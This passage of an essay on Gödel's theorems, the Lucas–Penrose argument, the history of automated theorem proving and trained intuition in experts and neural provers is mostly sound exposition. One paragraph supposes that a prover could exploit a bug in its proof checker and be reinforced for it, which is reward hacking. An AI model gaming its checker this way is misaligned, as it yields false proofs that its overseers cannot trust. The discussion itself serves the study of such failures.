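Turing used this to prove a completeness result for statements of the form "every number has property P", where one can check by calculation whether a given number has P. He showed that for every true statement of this kind, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose system proves it. Fermat's Last Theorem, which was still open in 1939, has this form, with P as the property of not coding a counterexample.

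A program that achieves this for Fermat's Last Theorem works roughly as follows. At step *n* it checks the numbers up to *n* for counterexamples. If it finds none, it lists T_n, as an ordinary notation for ω would. If it finds one, it lists a different system, S, which consists of everything the program ever lists plus the statement that all of it is consistent. So if there were a counterexample, the listed systems would together prove their own consistency, and by the second incompleteness theorem they would be inconsistent. Since S has their consistency as an axiom, it proves that there is no counterexample.

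However, this program is a notation for ω only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true. If the theorem were false, S would be inconsistent and would prove everything. So one must already know that the theorem is true to know that S is reliable. Turing wrote that the truth of the theorem "would really be assumed" in accepting the notation, and that a completeness result of this sort is of no value for finding out what is true. There is also no general method for telling which programs are good notations.

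One could try to avoid such tricks by requiring that what a system proves depend only on the ordinal, not on its notation. Turing showed that, with almost any reasonable notation, this requirement makes completeness impossible. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, calls the results equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that a stronger addition at each stage makes it possible to prove every truth of arithmetic, but the choice of notation is just as much of a problem there.

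Turing found a task that no fixed program can perform in every case, but this is not evidence that people can perform it. According to the biographical article *Alan Turing*, Turing at this time accepted uncritically that people recognise truths intuitively, and did not suggest what the brain does when this happens.

### The argument that minds are not machines

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that people do have such a power. The argument has four steps:

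1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system T.
2. If T is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G.
3. A human mind can see that G is true.
4. So the mind can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

One could build a machine that adds G to its axioms, then adds the new system's unprovable sentence, and so on forever. Lucas replies that this machine also has a formal system, and so there is a sentence it cannot produce. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas thinks beating them all at once is unnecessary, because if a mind is a machine, it must be some particular machine, and he claims he can beat any machine an opponent specifies.

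The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose mathematicians establish truths by following an algorithm that they can know is sound, meaning that it never yields a falsehood. Then they know that it is consistent and therefore that its sentence G is true. But the algorithm does not yield G, so it cannot be the whole of their method. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm". The conclusion that they use no algorithm at all requires the further premise that they could recognise their own algorithm as sound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Penrose also concludes that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

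The problem is in Lucas's third step. Replying to a similar earlier argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if T is consistent, then G", which T also proves. To go beyond the machine and establish G itself, a person must also know that T is consistent. In his 1967 paper, Benacerraf imagines a machine called Maud that applies Gödel's argument to itself and gets exactly as far as a person who lacks this knowledge.

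Benacerraf also worked out what does follow. Take a person who proves only truths, and a machine W about which three things hold:

- the person can prove that W includes basic arithmetic;
- the person can prove that everything W proves is also within the person's own reach;
- W can prove everything that follows logically from what the person can prove.

Since the person proves only truths, the person is consistent, and Benacerraf grants, for the sake of Lucas's argument, that the person can prove this. So W is consistent, and the person can prove that too. But then W can also prove it, which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem. At least one of the three assumptions must therefore be false. Lucas rejects the last one, but one could just as well reject one of the others. In that case the person may be a machine but be unable to find out which one. Watching the machine's output would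 not be enough, because constructing its sentence G requires its program.

In the rejoinder *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) accepts that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics. He also complains that mechanism has no content left if nobody can identify the machine. I don't think that is right, because anyone who claims that some program matches everything a mathematician can prove still denies precisely the power that Lucas attributes to minds.

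### Whether people know that they are consistent

Lucas argues that people are entitled to assert their own consistency. He says they contradict themselves only by mistake and withdraw one of the two statements when somebody points out the contradiction, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything. But people can resolve to remove contradictions without knowing that none remain. Lucas himself cites the contradictions in early set theory and admits that people might even have formalised arithmetic incorrectly.

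Most mathematicians are nevertheless confident, with good reason, that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But Lucas's argument requires people to be able to recognize the consistency of any consistent system an opponent may produce. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the philosopher Peter Koellner gives an example where this was impossible at the time. Let T be ordinary arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an additional axiom. Georg Kreisel had shown that the hypothesis can be put in the form "every number has property P". If it is false, a calculation would expose a counterexample, and T would be inconsistent. If it is true, T is consistent. So deciding whether T is consistent was exactly as hard as deciding whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

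People now know that this T is consistent, but they learned this from an AI-written proof of the hypothesis, not by examining T itself. One could reply that an ideal human mind would have seen it directly, but a mind that could do this for every system would already know whether each statement of the form "every number has property P" is true. As Koellner points out, an argument meant to show that minds surpass machines cannot start by assuming that minds have this ability.

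Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, does not accept the argument of *Shadows of the Mind*. In a 2009 paper he suggested a position between the two sides, that mathematicians may reason by a finite number of open-ended rules. Induction, for example, applies to any clearly defined property, including properties that nobody has yet found words for. Adding the concept of a true sentence of arithmetic and using induction with it lets one prove that every theorem of ordinary arithmetic is true, and so that arithmetic is consistent.

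This seems to me a good description of how people go beyond a given system. They extend its language and apply a familiar rule to the new vocabulary. This step requires a new concept, but a machine that has the concept could do the same, and a checker can verify the resulting proof.

### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorems apply to consistent systems, whereas people make mistakes and correct them. In a 1947 lecture, Turing pointed out that the theorems do not limit a machine in the same way if it is allowed to make mistakes. Lucas discusses Hartley Rogers's proposal for a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He objects that the machine might adopt the negation of G, which is false but leads to no contradiction. He also argues that the machine would still adopt and drop axioms by definite rules, so one could construct a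 sentence that the machine as a whole could not prove.

Lucas is right that such a machine could go wrong, but his more general objection fails. A machine can work through all statements of the form "every number has property P", with P again checkable by calculation. It asserts each statement, tests it on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and withdraws it as soon as a number fails. It therefore eventually withdraws every false statement and never withdraws a true one. The sentence G has this form, so the machine eventually gets G right for every consistent T.

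This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because no program can list exactly the statements that the machine will never withdraw, so they are not the theorems of any formal system. The drawback is that the machine has not proved its untested assertions and has no way to determine which of them are safe. But if seeing that G is true means confidently asserting it without a proof in T, with some risk of error, then a very simple machine can do something similar.

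### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas and Penrose. In a lecture to members of the American Mathematical Society, which *The Ethics of Logic* dates to 26 December 1951, he concluded only that at least one of two claims, and possibly both, must be true. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle.

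Suppose some machine can prove exactly what the human mind can prove. If the mind proves only truths, the machine is consistent, so by the first incompleteness theorem there is a truth it cannot prove. The mind cannot prove that truth either, and it cannot prove the negation, which is false, so there is a problem the mind can never settle.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and could eventually solve any problem. He did not think he could prove this, but he hoped a proof would become possible once someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that can apply to themselves, such as truth.

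Koellner examines Gödel's disjunction in a formal theory that covers truth, provability in a system and provability by an idealised human mind. The theory assumes that this mind makes no errors, draws every logical conclusion from what it knows, and knows that it knows each thing it knows. It even knows logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. William Reinhardt showed that the disjunction is a theorem of this theory, and that the ideal mind cannot know any particular machine to be its equal.

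But Reinhardt also proved that the theory allows the mind to be equivalent to some machine, and Timothy Carlson proved that the mind may even know this, as long as it does not know which machine it is. So nobody can refute mechanism from these assumptions, even though they give the mind far more power than any real mathematician has. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose confused the claim that we cannot know which machine we are with the claim that we are not machines.

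*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which supposes that one is a particular machine and reasons about what would follow. It needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability themselves, and such notions can lead to paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true". Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds a system with such notions in which Gödel's disjunction is still provable. But according to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory can formalise Penrose's argument in a straightforward way. The paper describes a theory in which his overall strategy works, but rejects the result as implausible because it depends on a pathological feature.

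### Theorems inside the system

If Lucas and Penrose were right, people could recognise truths, such as G, that have no proof in the system a machine uses. This would matter to the question of what minds are, but not to whether a machine can find a proof that exists. An exhaustive search would still eventually reach every provable theorem, including the Riemann hypothesis, which has a proof in Lean. Finding that proof did not require anyone to recognise a truth that Lean cannot prove.

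People might still be better than machines at recognising new axioms. But once they have stated one, such as the claim that Lean's present system is consistent, they can add it to Lean, and a machine can search for proofs that use it. To stay ahead of every machine as Lucas describes, people would have to find infinitely many such axioms without following a fixed rule. Mathematicians do not need to do this to prove any one theorem, because each proof uses only finitely many axioms.

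Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, recalls Turing's two faculties, intuition and ingenuity, and suggests that today's provers show that part of intuition can be learned. In Turing's own terms, though, they have mainly learned ingenuity, because Lean's rules determine which steps are valid and the network chooses among them. Turing could replace ingenuity with patience only because he allowed unlimited time, which real provers do not have.

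## Searching for a proof with and without hunches

A prover with unlimited time could find any formal proof that exists by checking every string of symbols in turn. Any other prover has to skip most of the strings and needs some basis for choosing which to skip.

### The cost of trying everything

Most strings are gibberish, so it is better to list only legal steps. Suppose there are 50 legal steps at every point and the proof takes 20 steps. That makes 50²⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁴. A computer that tried a billion paths a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to try them all, about 20 million times the age of the universe. Now suppose a guide ranks the 50 options and always puts the right one in its top two. Only 2²⁰ paths remain, about a million, and the same computer could try them all in about a thousandth of a second.

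The guide does not have to identify which of its top two options is right, or explain why, but it has to include the right step among them very reliably. If it does so only 90% of the time, it will keep the right step in its top two through all 20 steps in only about 12% of cases. Following the top five options is safer, but it leaves about 10¹⁴ paths, which take a little over a day to search. In real searches, a theorem usually has many proofs, which helps, but a step may also introduce any intermediate claim, so the number of options can be infinite.

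### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how much of this search a machine could avoid. *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (Gödel, 1956) describes a hypothetical machine that takes a formula and a number *n* and determines whether the formula has a proof *n* symbols long. Let φ(*n*) be the number of steps that the best such machine needs for the hardest formula. Gödel wanted to know how fast φ(*n*) grows.

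Gödel thought that if the number of steps a machine needs to decide whether a statement has a proof of *n* symbols grew only like *n* or *n*², machines could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". A mathematician would choose an *n* so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. For a proof of a million symbols, *n*² is 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. Listing all strings of that length would mean going through 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them, even with an alphabet of only ten symbols.

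Gödel thought such a machine was entirely possible, since nobody could show that the task needed more steps, and mathematicians had found shortcuts of this size for other problems. He wondered whether there was a similar shortcut for recognising prime numbers, and in 2002 three computer scientists found one.

The letter came to light only in the late 1980s. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, notes that one can see its question as the first formulation of P versus NP. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P contains those it can also solve quickly. Gödel's problem is in NP because a computer can check proofs quickly, and it is one of the hardest problems in NP. So if P equals NP, some machine can do what Gödel hoped, though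 its number of steps might grow as a much higher power of *n* than *n*².

Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they differ, no program is fast on every formula. That would not make any particular theorem hard to prove, and a guide could still work well on the theorems people care about.

### Hunches as a way of choosing

In the 1908 lecture *L'Invention Mathématique*, Henri Poincaré argued that discovery consists in choosing. He said that anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, but that almost all of the combinations are useless, and the inventor's skill is to avoid making the useless ones.

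Poincaré's main example was his own early work on Fuchsian functions, which repeat under certain transformations of the plane, somewhat as the sine of an angle repeats every 360 degrees. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs locked together. By morning he had shown that a class of these functions exists. Later, on a geological excursion, he was stepping onto an omnibus in Coutances when it occurred to him that the transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain of it, carried on with his conversation, and verified it when he got home. Two more ideas came to him just as suddenly, one on a walk by the sea and the other in the street during his military service.

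Poincaré's explanation begins with days of conscious work, which pick out the ideas that might be relevant and set them in motion. While the person rests or does something else, the unconscious mind mechanically forms a great many combinations of these ideas. Only the combinations that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. He thought beauty was a useful filter because people can take in a harmonious arrangement as a whole, which helps them notice a general law. The mathematician must then work consciously again to verify the idea and do the calculations, which in his experience never arrive ready-made.

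He called this a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weak. He could not observe the combinations that never reached consciousness, so he had to infer them from the few ideas that did. He considered the simpler explanation that rest refreshes the mind, and rejected it only as less probable. He also admitted that the feeling of certainty is sometimes wrong, and that the false ideas would usually have been elegant if they had been true. So even on his account, the sense of beauty is only a way to find candidates, which somebody still has to check.

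Poincaré concluded that no machine could do this work, because the rules for choosing are "felt rather than formulated". This is a good reason to doubt that a programmer could write the rules down, but it does not rule out a machine that learns them from examples, as people presumably do.

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard developed these ideas in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). MacTutor's *Jacques Hadamard's mathematician's mind* lists the book's stages of discovery as preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. Hadamard drew on his own experience and on surveys of mathematicians. In one survey, Edmond Maillet asked whether solutions came to them in dreams. Most of the 69 who answered had never had a mathematical dream, or had dreamt nonsense. In the best case, the mother of the mathematician Leonard Dickson had solved a geometry problem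 aloud in her sleep as a schoolgirl. Her sister took notes and had the answer in class the next day, but Dickson's mother did not.

A larger survey, by the journal *L'Enseignement mathématique*, had more than 30 questions, on topics from noise and the weather to the origin of the respondents' main discoveries. According to Poincaré, most of the replies supported his account. Hadamard complained that the survey had no questions about emotions or failures. Without questions about failures, the replies cannot show how well hunches guide a search, because someone who remembers one inspired moment on an omnibus may have forgotten twenty that came to nothing. Hadamard also asked colleagues how they thought, and most reported thinking in vague images rather than in words.

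George Pólya tried to describe the reasoning behind a good guess. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), he observed that when a conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible, especially if B had seemed unlikely. In terms of probability, A's new probability is its old probability divided by B's. If A had a probability of 10%, confirming B raises it to 12.5% if B had a probability of 80%, and to 50% if B had a probability of 20%.

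One of Pólya's examples is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which Leonhard Euler worked out in the 1730s. Euler knew that

sin *x* / *x* = 1 − *x*²/6 + …

and that this expression is zero when *x* is ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. A polynomial whose value at 0 is 1 can be written as a product with one factor for each of its zeros. The expression above has infinitely many zeros and so is not a polynomial, but Euler treated it like one:

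sin *x* / *x* = (1 − *x*²/π²)(1 − *x*²/4π²)(1 − *x*²/9π²) …

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives an *x*² coefficient of −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². In the first formula this coefficient is −1/6, so the sum must be π²/6.

Euler had no proof that he could treat the sine this way. But the result agreed with the value he had already calculated, about 1.644934, and the same method also gave a known series for π/4. Pólya thought these were good reasons to believe the result before there was a proof. A program could easily make the same checks. But Pólya's rule does not explain why Euler thought of comparing the sine to a polynomial.

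### Programs that did without hunches

The early theorem-proving programs had no sense of beauty and nothing like an unconscious. Logic Theorist, written in 1956 by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead derived mathematics from logic. Its programmers gave it rules of thumb to guide its search. It started from the theorem it had to prove and looked for an axiom or earlier theorem of a similar shape that it could turn into this goal by substitution. If that failed, it looked for a theorem of the form "if A then B", where B was the goal, and tried to prove A.

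One of the theorems is (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*, which means that if a statement implies its own negation, it is false. One of the axioms is (*p* ∨ *p*) → *p*, where ∨ means "or". Replacing *p* with ¬*p* gives (¬*p* ∨ ¬*p*) → ¬*p*. In *Principia*, A → B is short for ¬A ∨ B, so ¬*p* ∨ ¬*p* can be rewritten as *p* → ¬*p*, which gives the theorem.

The rules of thumb kept the search small, but they could also exclude the proof. Dean and Naibo (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that the method was incomplete, so it could not prove some theorems. It was also suited to one small part of logic. Similarity of shape is a reasonable clue when every formula consists of a few letters and connectives, but it would not have led Euler from sines to polynomials.

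In 1960 the logician Hao Wang reported a program that did much better without imitating people. It proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in less than three minutes of computing. In effect, it took each theorem apart to see whether it could be false. For (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p* to be false, *p* → ¬*p* must be true and ¬*p* must be false, so *p* is true. But *p* → ¬*p* is true only if *p* is false or ¬*p* is true, and both contradict *p* being true, so the theorem cannot be false.

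Each step removes one connective, so the process always ends, and the result is the same whichever connective the program removes first. The program therefore needs no guidance. However, some steps split the problem into two cases, and 40 such splits can produce about a trillion cases.

A more serious limitation is that the method only takes apart what is already in the theorem, while most mathematical proofs need something new. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always a perfect square. Induction does not work on this statement directly, because knowing that one sum is a square does not show that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, will produce another. It does work on the stronger claim that the sum is *n*². Pólya used the term "inventor's paradox" for the fact that a more ambitious claim can be easier to prove. Taking the original statement apart will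 not produce *n*², and Dean and Naibo note that there is no general way to calculate in advance how complicated a claim an induction will need.

William McCune's program EQP was the first to settle a well-known open question in this style. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not":

- *x* ∨ *y* = *y* ∨ *x*
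- (*x* ∨ *y*) ∨ *z* = *x* ∨ (*y* ∨ *z*)
- ¬(¬(*x* ∨ *y*) ∨ ¬(*x* ∨ ¬*y*)) = *x*

Steve Winker had proved by hand that they are enough if they guarantee two elements for which *x* ∨ *y* = *x*. In 1996 EQP found such elements by repeatedly deriving new equations, replacing equals with equals and simplifying the results. According to Dean and Naibo, the successful run took eight days and produced 49,548 equations from some 2.6 million attempted rewritings. The proof was 13 lines long.

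EQP searched using general settings, such as limits on the length of expressions and a rule for how often to use older equations. None of these settings depended on facts about Boolean algebra, and McCune had spent weeks on failed runs with other values. The *New York Times* reported that people would have called the proof creative if a human had found it. But Winker had supplied the step that made the search manageable, and the problem fitted into three short equations. A theorem in number theory or geometry may depend on hundreds of definitions, and its proof may need concepts that do not appear in its statement. In such cases, the length of a formula is a poor sign of its relevance.

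In 2020, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* that computers had "never solved a hard problem on their own".

### Whether finding proofs must stay hard

Dean and Naibo argue that this record has a deeper cause. They take settling open questions to be a central aim of mathematics, and they measure its difficulty by how hard it is to determine whether an arbitrary statement follows from the axioms. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for mathematics as a whole. It remains extremely hard even for small parts of mathematics, such as statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication. A program can settle all of these, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for every large enough *n*, any such program needs more than 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps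 to settle some statement of length *n*, where *c* is a fixed positive number. If *c* were 1/10, a statement of 100 symbols could require about 10³⁰⁸ steps. Dean and Naibo conclude that AI will not make settling open questions substantially easier.

The theorems concern the hardest statements of each length, and Dean and Naibo recognise that the questions mathematicians actually ask might be easier. Part of their reply, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, is that the machine successes they examined all amounted to statements of the form "there is a number with property P", where a program can check P. If such a statement is true, trying one number after another will eventually confirm it.

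In 2016, for example, a program proved that however you colour the numbers from 1 to 7825 red and blue, some three of them with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² will have the same colour. It did this by ruling out every colouring, and its proof took up 200 terabytes. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has the form "every number has property P", which no amount of checking individual numbers can confirm. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant open question of this form that automated methods had settled.

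That changed in 2026, though some of the year's results still fitted their pattern. Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another, was hard to find but quick to check. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) attributes it to a kind of learned intuition combined with extensive search. In July Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding material. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proportion of the relevant zeros known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The proof of the full hypothesis followed in November.

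So the logical form of the hypothesis was not the obstacle. Dean and Naibo had noted why it need not be. Numbers can code proofs, so "there is a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis" has the form "there is a number with property P". They also accepted that a machine might one day settle a question as major as this one, but expected it to do so by something like brute force.

Dean and Naibo use the term "brute force" very broadly, applying it even to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that looked for large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. The eight-dimensional version of the problem has more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ sets to consider. FunSearch used a language model to write and improve short programs for building such sets, and beat the previous record after about 2.5 million rounds. If this is brute force, then so is nearly every search in which someone tries ideas and checks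 them. A logician commenting on Dean and Naibo's summary similarly said that people looking for an idea are also doing a type of brute-force search. Using the term this broadly obscures the effect of guidance, which reduced the number of candidates from more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ to a few million.

Open questions are still hard for machines to settle. *Mathematicians will soon be out of a job* (Clark, 2026) reports that a Google system solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried from Paul Erdős's collection, and 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, at a few hundred dollars per problem. AI models did better in First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half of them within a week, with varying amounts of human help.

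These success rates depend heavily on who picks the problems, and we cannot predict them from theorems about the hardest possible statements. Those theorems rule out a method that settles every question, but not a guide that works well on many of the questions people ask, even if nobody can write it down as a list of rules.

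## Intuition as trained recognition, in experts and in neural networks

Experts in many fields rely on knowledge that they cannot write down. A doctor notices a few symptoms and thinks of a diagnosis at once, often without knowing which details suggested it. Herbert Simon, who had helped to write Logic Theorist, argued in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. Intuition is then no more mysterious than recognising a friend without being able to list the features of the friend's face.

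Simon modelled this with if-then rules called productions. For example, if the doctor sees certain symptoms, a certain diagnosis or further test comes to mind. A computer can store and apply such rules, so on this view a machine can have intuition in the same sense as a doctor.

### What chess players see

Most of the experimental evidence comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. They could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, using positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters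 placed the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and remember each group as a single item, rather than simply having better memories. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon also asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds. The pauses were similar when the players worked from memory, so a longer pause probably marked the start of a new chunk.

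The experiment tested only three players, but its result has held up well. In later experiments, masters kept a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because such boards contain some familiar groups of pieces by chance.

Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, review evidence that connects remembering chess positions with the separate skill of finding good moves. In one experiment, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds each, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster played only slightly below his usual strength against half a dozen grandmasters at once, which left him little time to calculate. Calculation matters too. Gobet and Chassy cite an experiment in which players chose considerably worse moves while a second task occupied their attention.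 This fits Simon's view that recognition and analysis work together.

There is less direct evidence about mathematics. Physicists solve routine problems within seconds, and a mathematician who sees a claim about the first *n* odd numbers may think of induction just as quickly. Simon's account explains this speed well, but it is less clear how it would explain an idea nobody has had before.

### Expertise without rules

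The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed with Simon that experts recognise what to do and need years of practice, but he denied that this recognition works by applying rules. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages of learning a skill. Novice chess players learn a numerical value for each piece, and a rule to exchange pieces whenever they capture more value than they lose. Advanced beginners also recognise features with no exact definition, such as a weakened king's side. Competent players choose a plan and use it to decide what to ignore. Proficient players see at once what they need to achieve, but still have to work out how. Experts usually see the move itself.

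Simon could reply that the expert still applies rules, only unconsciously. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus see no reason to think that the beginner's rules, or any others, play a role in expert performance. They also point out that a chess position contains several chunks, each of which may suggest a different move, and that Simon's theory does not explain how the player chooses one.

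In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions. This disproved the brothers' claim, recounted by Gobet and Chassy, that programs relying on rules and search, without intuition, could not play chess at expert level. The win shows that expert play does not require the human method, but it does not refute the brothers' description of human experts.

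Neural networks are a better test of the dispute, because they acquire a skill without anyone giving them rules for it. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network until the network produces the right outputs for the examples. Dreyfus welcomed this as a model of how past experience can affect present behaviour without stored rules, or even stored memories of particular cases. But he doubted that networks would achieve much, and wrote in 1992 that the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

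One reason for this doubt was that any set of examples fits more than one pattern, as with Kripke's "quus". Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount what they call a legend about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of woods with tanks hidden in them. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows, and it failed on new photographs. They concluded that a network would generalise as people do only if it had a similar structure and upbringing. Dreyfus later added that it would need a similar body, with a front and a back, and a stake in succeeding.

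However, the brothers made an exception for chess, where human needs and social habits hardly matter. They saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why networks could not succeed there. Formal proof seems similar to chess in this respect, because a network doesn't have to share anyone's sense of which steps are natural as long as its choices lead to proofs the checker accepts.

The success of neural networks supports Simon's main claim, that a machine can acquire expert judgement by learning to recognise patterns. It does not support his model of that judgement as a collection of if-then rules, since nobody wrote such rules for these networks and nobody can read them directly from the trained connections. As programs, networks do follow rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but Dreyfus was arguing about rules for the subject itself, such as chess or proofs. He was probably right that skill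 doesn't depend on rules of that kind, but this did not prevent machines from becoming skilled.

### When a trained hunch deserves trust

Recognition can also be wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied its successes in people such as firefighters, tried to settle their differences and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and people must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through practice and feedback.

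Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it. Long-range political forecasters fail the first condition, and in a study lasting many years they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also be misleading. One early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. Because he did not wash his hands, he infected the patients he examined, and his hunches kept coming true.

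Confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, which is easy to check, but about half the students at some leading universities got it wrong.

A proof checker satisfies the first condition almost perfectly, because its rules don't change and the same step in the same situation always has the same result. It also gives fast feedback on as many attempts as the prover can make, while a human mathematician may wait months for a referee's opinion on one proof. A prover connected to a checker can't skip the checking the way people do with the bat-and-ball problem.

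The feedback is still incomplete, because a legal step need not be a good one. If a step doesn't lead to a proof, it may have been bad, or the prover may have followed it up badly. If every attempt at a theorem fails, the prover has no successful proof to learn from, so it also needs easier problems to practise on.

Practice on one sort of problem may not help with another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and mention auditors who are good with accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting fraud. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that learned from its own attempts in Lean, may be similar. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved the two algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledge its limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

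A faulty checker would reinforce mistakes, much like the doctor's unwashed hands. If a prover in training found a bug like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the checker would count each use as a success, and training would make the prover use the bug more often. Mistakes in translating practice problems into Lean do less damage, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and proving or disproving it is useful practice.

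### How a neural prover chooses a step

AlphaProof's search descends from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo* compares proving a theorem to playing a game in which the moves are proof steps and the prover wins if Lean accepts the finished proof. The network supplies trained judgement by giving each tactic a probability, which ranks them, and by estimating how much work is left in the proof, where AlphaZero would estimate a player's chance of winning.

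A search that always followed the highest probability would never recover from a bad first impression. One that treated all the options alike would waste the network's advice. Programs of this family therefore choose the tactic with the highest value of

Q(*s*,*a*) + *c* · P(*s*,*a*) · √N(*s*) / (1 + N(*s*,*a*)).

Here *s* is the current state of the proof and *a* is a tactic that the prover could try. The other symbols are:

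- P(*s*,*a*), the probability that the network gave the tactic at the start;
- N(*s*), the number of times the search has already chosen a tactic in this state;
- N(*s*,*a*), the number of times it chose this particular tactic;
- Q(*s*,*a*), the average of the estimates that came back from those tries, on a scale from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (as good as proved);
- *c*, a constant that sets how much weight untested options get.

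Q records how well the tactic has done so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics that the network rated highly. The bonus shrinks as the search tries a tactic more often, because N(*s*,*a*) is in the denominator.

Suppose the goal is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The search has made 16 tries from this state, so √N(*s*) is 4, and *c* is 1. These numbers are invented:

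| Tactic | P | Tries so far | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify the formula | 0.60 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Induction on *n* | 0.30 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Treat even and odd *n* separately | 0.10 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

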